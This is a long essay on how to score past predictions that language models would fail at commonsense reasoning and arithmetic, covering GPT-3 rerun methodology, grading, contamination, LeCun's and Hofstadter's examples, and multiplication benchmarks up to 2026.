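In their reply, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 prompts, nearly the whole 2020 set. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, up from 45% two years earlier, which they called "only a slight improvement".

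When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post tried all 15 of the post's prompts on it and reported that it answered every one correctly. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked some newer examples. In one, Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income, and the table left out several states. Todd gave o1 the same request, and it listed all 50.

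### What goes wrong when people rerun only the failures

Alexander tried only questions that an older model had got wrong. A rerun like that can show improvement but not decline, as Davis and Marcus immediately pointed out. In their example, GPT-3 correctly worked out in 2020 how many frogs were on a log (six, minus two, plus three), but the 2022 version answered 5.

The method can also show improvement where there is none. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. If we ask it 100 questions and then rerun only the 50 or so it failed, the same model will get about 25 of them right, and those failures will look fixed.

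How bad this gets depends on how random the answers are. Let p be a question's chance of a right answer on any one run. Let m be the average of p over all the questions, and v its variance, which measures how much p differs from question to question. Among the questions that fail the first time, the expected share that an unchanged model gets right the second time is

m − v/(1 − m)

If the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, v is zero and half of the failures look fixed on a rerun. If it has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, v is 0.16 and 18% of the failures look fixed. If it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong, none of the failures look fixed, so rerunning only the failures creates no false improvement.

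Rerunning prompts that a model failed can produce successes even without a better model, as happened with GPT-3 in 2020. Before their real test, Marcus and Davis tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and threw out every prompt that got a reasonable answer, so they kept only failures. When Summers-Stay ran those prompts on GPT-3, 45% of the answers were successes. The game's version had its own settings, so the two tests didn't use quite the same model, but nobody had built a better one in between.

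GPT-3 had already answered at least one of Alexander's "fixed" questions successfully. In the Technology Review article, GPT-3 continues a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by bringing up the Cremation Association of North America. In the other of two runs, made the same month, it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, and Marcus and Davis marked that a success.

GPT-2 did far worse than a coin flip on questions of this sort, so its failure still stands. The improvement from the first GPT-3 to the 2022 version is doubtful. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of the six article prompts correctly on any run, it would get four or more right about a third of the time without any change to the model.

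To avoid the problem, a tester has to rerun the questions the old model got right as well as the ones it got wrong, and run all of them on both the old model and the new one. The tester can then compare how many questions went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. Companies retire old models, so anyone who hopes to make this comparison later should run the questions many times while the old model is still available.

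### The model and its settings

Marcus's table of states came from the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o, although o1 had been available to paying customers for months. His example therefore fairly showed what most people got, but it was a poor guide to what the technology could do. Todd's check was also limited. He ran each request once, replaced Marcus's question about vowels in the names of Canadian provinces with one about US states, and showed only that the errors Marcus had spotted were gone. He said that the tables probably still contained some mistakes.

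Even with the same model, different settings can produce very different answers. One setting, the temperature T, controls how the software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. The chance of choosing a token with probability p is proportional to p^(1/T). At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. In the limit as T approaches 0, it always picks the most likely token. Marcus and Davis had most of their prompts run twice, once at temperature 0 and once at Summers-Stay's preferred settings, a temperature of 0.7 with a penalty on repeated words. In 2022 they used only the default settings, which included a temperature of 0.7.

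The table takes the first 21 prompts that appear in both years and that Summers-Stay had run both ways.

| Run | Temperature | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 0.7, with a penalty on repetition | 2 |
| Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | 0.7 | 8 |

The result depends on which 2020 runs the newer model is compared with. It gained six questions and lost none against the more random runs, but gained two and lost eight against the runs at temperature 0. These prompts come from the start of the list, which is mostly about food, drink and household objects, so the full list may show a smaller gap. Even so, the 2020 figure of 45% mixes the two settings, while the 2022 figure of 50% doesn't.

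The samples were also too small. With 157 answers in one year and 80 in the other, a difference of five percentage points is consistent with anything from a real decline of 9 points to a real gain of 18. In 2020, Marcus and Davis said that they had designed the questions to be hard and had included near duplicates. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the collection to measure progress. They used it that way themselves two years later, but only because Alexander had done so first.

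The tester should use one setting, ask each model every question at least ten times, and report how often the model answers each one correctly.

### Strict and lenient grading

Davis and Marcus counted an answer as a success only if it had no errors of content and no significant errors of style. In one story, a restaurant serves soup without a spoon. They marked GPT-3's continuation as a failure, though they described it as "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork".

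That rule makes sense for testing whether anyone can trust the output, but it also makes long answers more likely to fail. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a slip, a one-sentence answer passes 90% of the time and a five-sentence answer only 59% of the time. The 2022 version tended to finish the story and then add some advice, which gave it extra chances to go wrong. The reader who tried the prompts on GPT-4 told it to use 50 words or fewer, which removed most of those chances.

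Sometimes both sides graded nearly the same answer. In one prompt, a lawyer with stained trousers considers wearing an expensive bathing suit to court. The 2022 version of the model had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, but added that this would not normally be appropriate and suggested how to explain it to the judge. Alexander gave this half a point because the story clearly led to that outcome and the model had noted the problem. Marcus printed the same answer as an example that had "stood the test of time".

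Counting failures can also hide a real change, because it treats subtle and bizarre errors the same. Davis and Marcus wrote that the newer version was much less apt to give "risibly bizarre" answers and that its errors had become subtler. The "flawed" category doesn't show this change either, because 10% of the answers fell into it in both years. The gap between the two years stays at about five points whether one counts those answers as right, wrong or half right.

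A better procedure is to write the grading rule first, shuffle the old and new answers together, and give them to two graders who don't know which model wrote each one. A scale with more than three levels would have shown the improvement that both sides acknowledged.

### Rewording the question

Alexander thought some of the questions were flawed. In one prompt, the narrator leaves keys in a pub and goes home, and the text ends "My keys are now". The 2022 version's completion put them in the narrator's purse. Alexander found that reasonable, because people who use "now" this way usually mean that something has changed. He tried a plainer wording, and in that completion the keys were gone by the next morning. When he rewrote the prompt as a question with a space for the answer, the model's answer was that the keys were on the table in the bar.

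Alexander had the same complaint about a prompt in which someone grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and speaks fluent "___", which the model filled in with "Spanish". Spanish isn't a silly guess, since Americans don't normally tell each other in English that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked for such a person's most likely first language, the model said English.

He was right about both prompts. GPT-3 learned to continue text, and nothing in those sentences marks them as logic puzzles. Still, rewording a question until the model answers correctly shows only that it can do so, and most users ask once, in whatever words come to mind. Critics can also reword a question until the model fails.

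Both sides could agree on perhaps five wordings of a question before anyone runs them, let either side veto ambiguous ones, and count every result. If a model gets four of the five right, that is a useful result that neither "it can do this" nor "it can't" describes very well.

### Contamination

By March 2023, all 15 of Alexander's prompts had been online for more than two and a half years. If GPT-4's training data included them, a perfect score may partly reflect memory. The right answers were online too, although some people doubted that a model would learn them from pages about GPT-3's blunders, which mostly repeat the blunders. In 2020 Marcus and Davis explained that a table too wide for a doorway should go through on its side or without its legs, and *My Bet* prints correct continuations with tick marks next to them.

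Outsiders couldn't check the training data because OpenAI kept it secret, as Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM. His complaint is fair, but it also means that the model's success isn't evidence for either side.

Publishing a test question doesn't guarantee that later models will answer it correctly. One of the six article prompts, in which Janet and Penny argue about buying Jack a toy top, goes back to the computer scientist Eugene Charniak in 1972. GPT-3 failed it almost half a century later, in 2020, and the newer version failed it again in 2022.

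Alexander guarded against contamination by trying a similar question alongside each old one, and found no sign that anyone had added the answers by hand. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded only a couple of the prompts, and got equally good results. A thorough tester would write a similar new question for every old one, check that the old model scores the same on both sets, keep the new questions offline, and then run both sets on the new model. If the new model does well on the old questions but badly on the new ones, it has memorized the answers, but if it does equally well on both, it has probably learned more than those answers.

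### The question or the kind of question

Even if a rerun avoids all these faults and the new model answers every old question correctly, the critic was wrong only if they predicted failure on those specific questions, not just on questions like them.

In his reply to Alexander, Marcus wrote that what matters is whether the "general phenomena" recur, not the "specific strings" that he and Davis had tested. He named six areas of trouble: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning; keeping track of objects and people; and non sequiturs. His offer to bet on GPT-4 was also about kinds of failure rather than particular prompts.

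This is a sensible position, since the cranberry juice question matters only as a test of physical reasoning. But "physical reasoning" has no boundaries. It covers everything from stirring coffee with a pen to designing a suspension bridge. When models master the easy cases, a critic can move to harder ones and truthfully report that physical reasoning still fails. Alexander described this cycle, and Marcus answered that the goalposts hadn't moved since he and Davis set them out in a 2019 book. Both can be right if the original goal was broad enough to include the harder cases.

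A class of questions becomes testable when someone writes a rule for generating them, has ordinary people answer a sample, and compares their scores with the models'. SimpleBench comes close to this for written puzzles. It has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%. The site used to report that they beat every model, including one called Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. By November 2026, the SimpleBench team had crossed out that sentence and the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's description of human reasoning. Nine people are a small baseline sample, but humans no longer seem to have a lead over models on this kind of question.

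In 2023 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that language models failed. It asked for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word occurs twice in a row and exactly two where a word occurs three times in a row. This is easy for a person, because the repeats use up ten words and the other ten only have to differ from the words next to them. Taylor predicted that by 2025 models might solve "this exact prompt", but that "probably something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved".

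*2025 in AI predictions* records her own verdict, which is that the forecast was false and that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Read literally, the forecast may have been true, because "something nearby" requires only one easy puzzle that models still failed. Anyone can produce thousands of nearby puzzles by changing the length and the number of repeats, and a short program can check the solutions. The program's author would first have to decide whether a word that occurs three times in a row also counts as occurring twice in a row, which the original puzzle doesn't specify.

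### LeCun's table

In January 2022, LeCun based a very general claim on one example, that when someone pushes a table, the things on it move too. He argued that text alone would never teach a model this, and that even a hypothetical GPT-5000 wouldn't know it. In the interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he explains that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this background knowledge may be the basis of common sense.

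Taken literally, LeCun's statement means that no future text model could learn this one fact, which is a very strong claim. Today's models answer the question easily, but that doesn't settle whether he was wrong. Most of them trained on images as well as text, so a defender can say that the knowledge came from the images. The interview also creates a contamination problem, because people posted transcripts online that discuss what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table.

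Better evidence comes from a prompt that Marcus and Davis used in August 2020, before the interview, in which a sack of potatoes lies on top of a bag of flour. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, wrote at both settings that you need to move the potatoes to get at the flour. The prompt is similar to LeCun's example, and GPT-3's answer shows that text carries some information about objects resting on other objects.

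A tester could go further with a set of neighbors, because the obvious answer to LeCun's question isn't always right. An object moves with the table only as long as friction can drag it along, which requires

a ≤ μg

where a is the table's acceleration, μ the coefficient of static friction between the object and the table, and g the acceleration of gravity. With μ at 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 meters per second squared. Jerk the table harder than that and the object slides. A ball may roll at a much gentler push, a tall vase may tip over, and dishes stay put when a magician whips away the tablecloth. A model that had only memorized the interview would say "it moves too" every time.

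LeCun's narrow claim that text can't teach this sort of thing has failed, but that doesn't refute his larger argument. In the same interview he said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to learn about the visual world by watching video. A written question about a table doesn't test any of those claims. The example was memorable, but it was poor evidence because it can be written down in one sentence, while LeCun's case rests on things that people and animals learn without words.

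### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In the same month as Alexander's rerun, The Economist published Hofstadter's essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3's answer was October of 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, its answer was that they typically eat toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 "has no idea that it has no idea". Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls email exchanges that month in which Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

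*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* responds by changing the prompt. If the user first tells GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "yo be real", it does so. Slides on the US National Academies website, which cite the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, show the same method. Told to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense, GPT-3 correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona and rejected Hofstadter's question about the Golden Gate Bridge.

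So had GPT-3 been able to spot nonsense all along? One commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* objected that the instruction gives away most of the answer, and the objection is easy to put into numbers. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the wording would be if the question were nonsense than if it were sensible. Hardly anyone asks nonsense questions, so suppose that the odds beforehand are 1 to 9,999. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1), a reader needs evidence with a strength of about 40,000. Once somebody announces that some of the questions will be nonsense, the odds beforehand might be 1 to 2, and a strength of 8 is enough. A cheap clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, could supply that without any understanding of either.

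Other commenters tried their own questions and got mixed results. One found that GPT-3 also said "yo be real" when asked for the names of Warren Harding's great-grandparents, a reasonable question with an obscure answer. Another reran those questions, had the software choose the best of 20 attempts at each, and mostly got the sensible reply that no record existed. But with this setup, GPT-3 dismissed the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla instead of answering no.

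A test made up only of nonsense questions can't show whether a model wrongly rejects sensible ones, since a program that rejects everything would get full marks. The test also needs ordinary questions and sensible questions with unknown answers, and a count of how often the model rejects them. Each question needs a fresh conversation. If Hofstadter and Bender asked theirs in one session, as the essay seems to imply, the first silly answer became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing and made the next one more likely. Somebody should also check that the nonsense questions have no real answers. The essay's first example asks for the world record for walking across the English Channel, but a commenter pointed out that a man did cross it on foot, through the tunnel, in about 11 hours.

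The fairest rerun came about half a year later, when a commenter reported that the newly released ChatGPT handled all of the questions without the "yo be real" prompt. That settles whether a later model could answer these particular questions. Hofstadter never predicted that later models would fail them. He wrote that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognize absurd input. His only forecast was that a machine with real self-knowledge was at least decades away, and he added "please don't hold me to this".

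Hofstadter changed his mind about something larger in 2023. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces parts of an interview in which he says he would never have thought that "deep thinking could come out of a network" whose signals travel in only one direction. He said the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people terrified him and that he thought about it almost all the time. His change of mind isn't a test result, so it doesn't count as a defeat for the critics. It also wasn't very sudden. By 2014 he was telling a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, and admitting that he had been "dead wrong" to suggest in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. His published essays showed much less of this worry than his private remarks.

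### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a test that avoids most of these faults. They collected social-media posts in which the latest models failed at something easy, sorted the failures by the ability involved, and wrote new questions for each ability. A question had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, and they ran 18 models on it repeatedly. They have published only about a fifth of the questions, which limits contamination.

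The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. With four chances, each of the five got at least one right answer in every family, so these models could do every kind of task in the exam, but not consistently.

Much of the drop from 97% to 86% would occur even without a hidden weakness. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97^4 of the time, or about 89%.

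Much as Marcus and Davis did with AI Dungeon, Kelly and colleagues also selected exam questions for failure. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The best models' error rate on ordinary easy questions is therefore probably lower than 3%, and later models will look somewhat better than those five partly by luck.

The biggest change since 2020 is where the errors occur. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less there than it did with text. Only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in visual tasks, using 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text in images, counting and following moving objects. It confirmed that people find the tasks easy before testing any models, so its questions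 don't depend on earlier model failures. Marcus and Davis's prompts were all text, but a critic looking for failures in late 2026 would do better to use images.

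## Arithmetic and mathematics

Predictions about arithmetic are the easiest to check, because every sum has one right answer and anyone can make up sums that no model has seen. The best-known of these predictions is half a sentence in an appendix.

### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller ran their test in December 2019, using a website that offered a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about half the size of the largest version. When prompted for the sum of three and five, the model produced the answers seven, six, ten and five. One continuation was a conversation that never gave an answer, and several read like fan fiction.

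"Climbing towards NLU" asked GPT-2 to add three and five, to illustrate how existing models might do on a reading-comprehension benchmark that involves sums. GPT-2 failed, and the paper said the problem was beyond the "current" capability of GPT-2 and of "any pure LM". It is fairest to score that sentence as a claim that no pure language model could ever do the sum. A generous reader could apply "current" to the whole sentence, which would limit the claim to the language models of 2019. But the rest of the paper argues that the amount of training text makes no difference, which implies that a bigger GPT-2 should fail too.

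GPT-3's results disproved Bender and Koller's claim before the conference for their paper took place in July 2020. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it was a "pure" language model by their definition, and it got 100% of two-digit additions right when given some worked examples. OpenAI published these results in May, after Bender and Koller had finished writing, so they weren't ignoring the evidence.

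This does little to weaken their larger argument, which didn't require the arithmetic example. They treated arithmetic as something outside language, like coconuts and bears. But the web is full of sums printed next to their answers, so a model can learn which number follows "three plus five equals" without knowing what eight coconuts look like.

The same paper makes a second claim about calculation. Bender and Koller argued that a model could not work out a Java program's output if it had trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but had seen no examples of what any program does when it runs, because the code alone doesn't contain that information. They conceded that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which list inputs with the expected outputs, and that a model equipped to interpret them would have "partial grounding". Every model trained on real code has seen unit tests,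 so this claim is close to impossible to score.

### Did GPT-3 learn to add?

GPT-3's accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A 13-billion-parameter version, built the same way, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. Increasing the model's size raised that accuracy to 100%, an improvement the critics had said size would not bring.

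People immediately disagreed about what GPT-3 had learned. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. Skeptical readers answered that they would expect the same mistake from a model that had memorized single-digit sums and was applying them column by column. They added that the search covered only sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and would have missed a diet page that adds 200 calories to 150.

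nostalgebraist had a different objection, which was that the researchers had put 50 solved sums in front of each question. Anyone who can add doesn't need 50 examples. "What information is conveyed by example #50 that wasn't already known by example #49?" Either the model had picked up ordinary arithmetic from text, in which case the examples should hardly matter, or it could learn arbitrary new rules on the spot, which would be astonishing and which nobody had shown. A test with made-up arithmetic, in which the plus sign means something new, would have helped to separate the two.

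The numbers in the table suggest a mixture of memorization and calculation. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could plausibly memorize all the sums. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and GPT-3 got 80% of those right even though the search found under 1% of them, so it must have been doing more than looking up answers. But if it had been adding column by column with a fixed error rate per column, 80% accuracy at three digits would imply about 75% at four, and it got only about 25%. Whatever GPT-3 had learned worked much better on numbers that are common in text.

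Later work on the insides of smaller models also found a method between recalling answers from a memorized table and calculating them as taught in school. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarizes studies in which models represent numbers as combinations of waves, and some parts of the network estimate the size of the answer while others work out its exact digits.

### Why long multiplication is hard

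Take 99 × 55, one of Bolton and colleagues' examples. Working from the right, as on paper:

- Units: 9 × 5 = 45. Write 5, carry 4.
- Tens: 9 × 5 + 9 × 5 + 4 = 94. Write 4, carry 9.
- Hundreds: 9 × 5 + 9 = 54. Write 4, carry 5.
- Thousands: 5.

A person finds the leading 5 of the answer, 5,445, last, because it depends on every carry before it. A language model that answers at once has to write that 5 first, so it must do the whole calculation within the network's fixed number of layers before it produces any digits. By contrast, 40 × 22 = 880 has no carries, so each digit can be worked out separately.

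Longer numbers make this worse in two ways. When two numbers are added, the carry is never more than 1, but in 99 × 99 the tens column passes on a carry of 17. And as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, the work in addition grows in proportion to the number of digits n, while long multiplication needs n² one-digit products. If each product goes wrong with probability ε and nothing corrects the errors, the chance that all of them are right is

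(1 − ε)^(n²)

| Digits in each factor | One-digit products | All right if ε = 1% | All right if ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 96% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 9 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 81 | 44% | 99.2% |
| 20 | 400 | 2% | 96% |

Language models can also make mistakes when adding partial products. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B tried to multiply 62 by 79. It correctly wrote the two partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

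Writing out the steps makes long multiplication easier for a language model. The model can write "45, carry 4", read that back, and move on to the next column, so no step is harder than a one-digit product and a small addition. The number of steps still grows with the square of the number of digits, but each step is much less likely to go wrong. With a code interpreter, the model only has to write 99*55 and copy the result, so the length of the numbers hardly matters.

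### *Faith and Fate*

Three years after GPT-3, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed argument that language models could not learn to multiply. It reported that GPT-4, when asked directly, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. If the nine one-digit products were the only source of error, 59% accuracy would correspond to an error rate of about 6% on each of them.

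The researchers then tried to fix the problem by training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers, covering nearly every pair of numbers up to a certain size. It became almost perfect at those sizes but failed on larger numbers. Training on problems with every step written out gave the same pattern. They also continued training long after the scores had leveled off, because networks sometimes start to generalize suddenly when trained this way. The extra training made no difference. It cost $50,000 for the version trained on answers alone and $40,000 for the version trained on written-out steps.

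They attributed the results to the models matching pieces of a problem to pieces they had seen in training. The intermediate calculations needed for an unfamiliar product had appeared more often in the training data when a model got the product right than when it got it wrong. A model can also get some digits right without doing the full multiplication. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two factors. In one set of four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

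Dziri and colleagues' experiments are good evidence about the models of 2023, but the conclusions they drew were a forecast. They wrote that generating text one piece at a time was a basic obstacle for models, and that telling a model to write out its steps would not remove it. They also offered proofs that the chance of a wrong answer approaches certainty as problems get longer. Elsewhere they were more careful, writing that such models "could be" inherently limited and that they lacked the budget to test more training.

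The proofs are valid, but they depend on an assumption about recovery. Let ε be the chance of a new error at each step, and c the chance of getting back to a right value after an error. For a long chain of steps, the proof limits accuracy to at most

c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong input would lead to the right output only by coincidence. That assumption puts the limit close to zero. But a model that rereads its working and redoes bad lines doesn't depend on coincidence to recover, which raises c. If ε is 1% and c is 50%, the limit is 98%. The proof does not rule out this kind of correction, which OpenAI trained o1 to do a year later.

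### Longer multiplication, 2024–2026

The first reasoning models could handle larger numbers than earlier models, but they still failed when the numbers got long enough. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o had trouble starting at four. Some of the remaining errors came from skipping steps. When one user asked o3-mini to multiply two 13-digit numbers, it responded that carrying out all the steps would take a long time and gave a wrong answer. When the user told it to do the steps anyway, it got the answer right.

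*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models without long reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division, and that those that did better used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

In an informal test, *Are LLMs any good at mental math* gave many models the same seven products to work out, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit numbers. The models averaged 96% on the first and 0% on the last. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right in all five attempts. Since the products are public and never change, some of the improvement could be due to contamination.

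*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) avoids that problem by using 220 questions, 20 at each length, and allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers. Twenty such products take 8,000 one-digit multiplications, so with no failures, the error rate per step, ε, is probably below 0.04%, compared with about 6% for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because newer models can also catch and fix their errors, but *Faith and Fate* said written steps could not bring this improvement.

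### Answering at once

Models that write only the answer have improved much less. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems and allowed ten tokens per answer, too few to show any working. The best model got 61% right. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, as one would expect from the worked example.

The wrong answers were often close. For one model, Qwen3.5-2B, they were off by 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit was still odd or even like the correct one 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random guessing.

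Researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere studied how networks learn to multiply two four-digit numbers. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that networks with two to twelve layers stayed below 1% accuracy with standard training. With modified training, a two-layer network reached 99%, according to Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025). So a small network can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, but ordinary training doesn't lead it to a method that works. This supports the critics' claim that more of the same training wouldn't be enough, but counts against the stronger claim that the architecture can't do it.

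Language models made mistakes even when adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model without a code interpreter got markedly worse as the numbers grew. Most errors were of two types. In one, the model carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In the other, it misaligned the numbers. For example, if 555,555 slips one place to the left before 123,456 is added, the sum comes out as 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.

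Bie and colleagues at Google concluded in February 2026 that "scaling alone is not likely to solve the problem". By October, the best models in Mohsenvand's test made no errors on sums shorter than 300 digits. But the two tests used different prompts, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain came from scale, so the prediction can't be scored yet.

### Tokens and the letters in "strawberry"

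Language models have trouble with long numbers partly because of how software splits text into tokens. GPT-5's software cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any one or two left over at the end. So 7,000,000 becomes 700, 000 and 0, while 12,000,000 becomes 120, 000 and 00. When the model adds 5,000,000 to 7,000,000, the groups in the answer don't line up by place value with the groups in the numbers being added. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and that models which use one token per digit didn't show this pattern.

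Tokenization also explains the most famous failure of this kind, miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The model receives the word as one token or a few, each represented by an identifying number that doesn't show its letters. To count the letters, the model must have learned the spelling of each token from other text.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 correctly reversed the letters of a word less than 1% of the time, even with 100 examples to follow. But it could recover a word about two-thirds of the time when a random symbol or space separated each letter from the next, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The second task was easier for the model, probably because the extra symbols force the software to split the word into single letters.

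Written steps help with counting letters, as they do with multiplication. If the model first spells the word out with spaces, every letter gets its own token and the model can count them one by one. It can also count them with a line of code. Miscounted letters were good evidence that models don't process text as people do, but because asking for the spelling could remove the obstacle, they were a poor basis for predicting what later models could do.

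Tokenization doesn't fully explain bad arithmetic. Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B has a separate token for every digit, yet it answered only 29% of Bolton and colleagues' multiplication problems correctly.

### From competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

Many people on both sides of the debate expected language models to learn arithmetic first and advanced mathematics later, if at all, because people learn in that order. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an especially difficult contest for high-school students. The abstract of a paper by Bie and colleagues mentions both these results and models' mistakes in addition.

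In 2026 models went from solving contest problems to answering some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

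A model that slips up on long sums can still produce 17 million correct lines if a checker catches its mistakes. Suppose a proof needs n steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of a correct proof is 0.9^n, which is practically zero for 10,000 steps. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, it needs about n/0.9 attempts on average, or some 11,000. Errors then add attempts instead of ruining the proof. Dziri and colleagues recommended something similar in 2023, when they suggested adding planning modules and methods for refining answers. Whether critics get credit for the checker's contribution depends on the scorer's rule for tools.

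Many readers inferred from the predictions about arithmetic that a system that can't reliably add has no future in mathematics. The proofs refute that inference, but not the predictions themselves, which were about a different task.

### Scores for the three settings

| Setting | Early result | Recent result | Verdict on "language models can't calculate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-3, 2020: 100% on two-digit sums, about 10% on five-digit ones | Small models, October 2026: 25% to 61% of products up to 3 × 4 digits | False for short sums; true of small models on longer products; open for the largest models |
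| Written steps | GPT-3 trained on written working, 2023: near-perfect at familiar sizes, failure beyond them | GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026: 217 of 220, every product right | False, except for occasional errors on sums of 300 digits or more |
| Calculator or code | Gemini 2.5 Pro with code, tested by Bie and colleagues: close to perfect on sums of up to 100 digits | The same method, now routine | False, apart from slips in calling the tool or copying its answer |

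The first row shows the critics' best result. The claim in 2020 that predicting the next token would not by itself make a model good at long multiplication was right about most models for years, and is still right about small ones. Critics who expected the same of models that write out their working were wrong.

### What still goes wrong

The strongest models' errors in Mohsenvand's test all came on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got three of 40 such sums wrong. The 40 sums have 26,000 columns in total, so if each wrong answer came from one slip, the model slipped about once in 8,700 columns. A calculator would have made no errors, so the model was evidently working without one. The wrong answers looked exactly like the right ones and came well within the token limit, so nothing would have warned a user.

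Weaker models fail more visibly. Five models with downloadable weights solved between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems, and missed the others mostly because they ran out of tokens before finishing. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did worse when it wrote out its steps, getting 3 right with them and 23 without.

Mohsenvand then took that smallest model and got all 220 right. The system shows the model three cells of a worksheet at a time, the model supplies one digit, the carry and the next operation, and ordinary software moves the view. Only 2,446 different views can occur, so Mohsenvand checked them all. He proved in Lean that a model that is right on every view is right on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software works correctly. He also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee when the model can read its earlier steps at each new step,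 as a reasoning model does.

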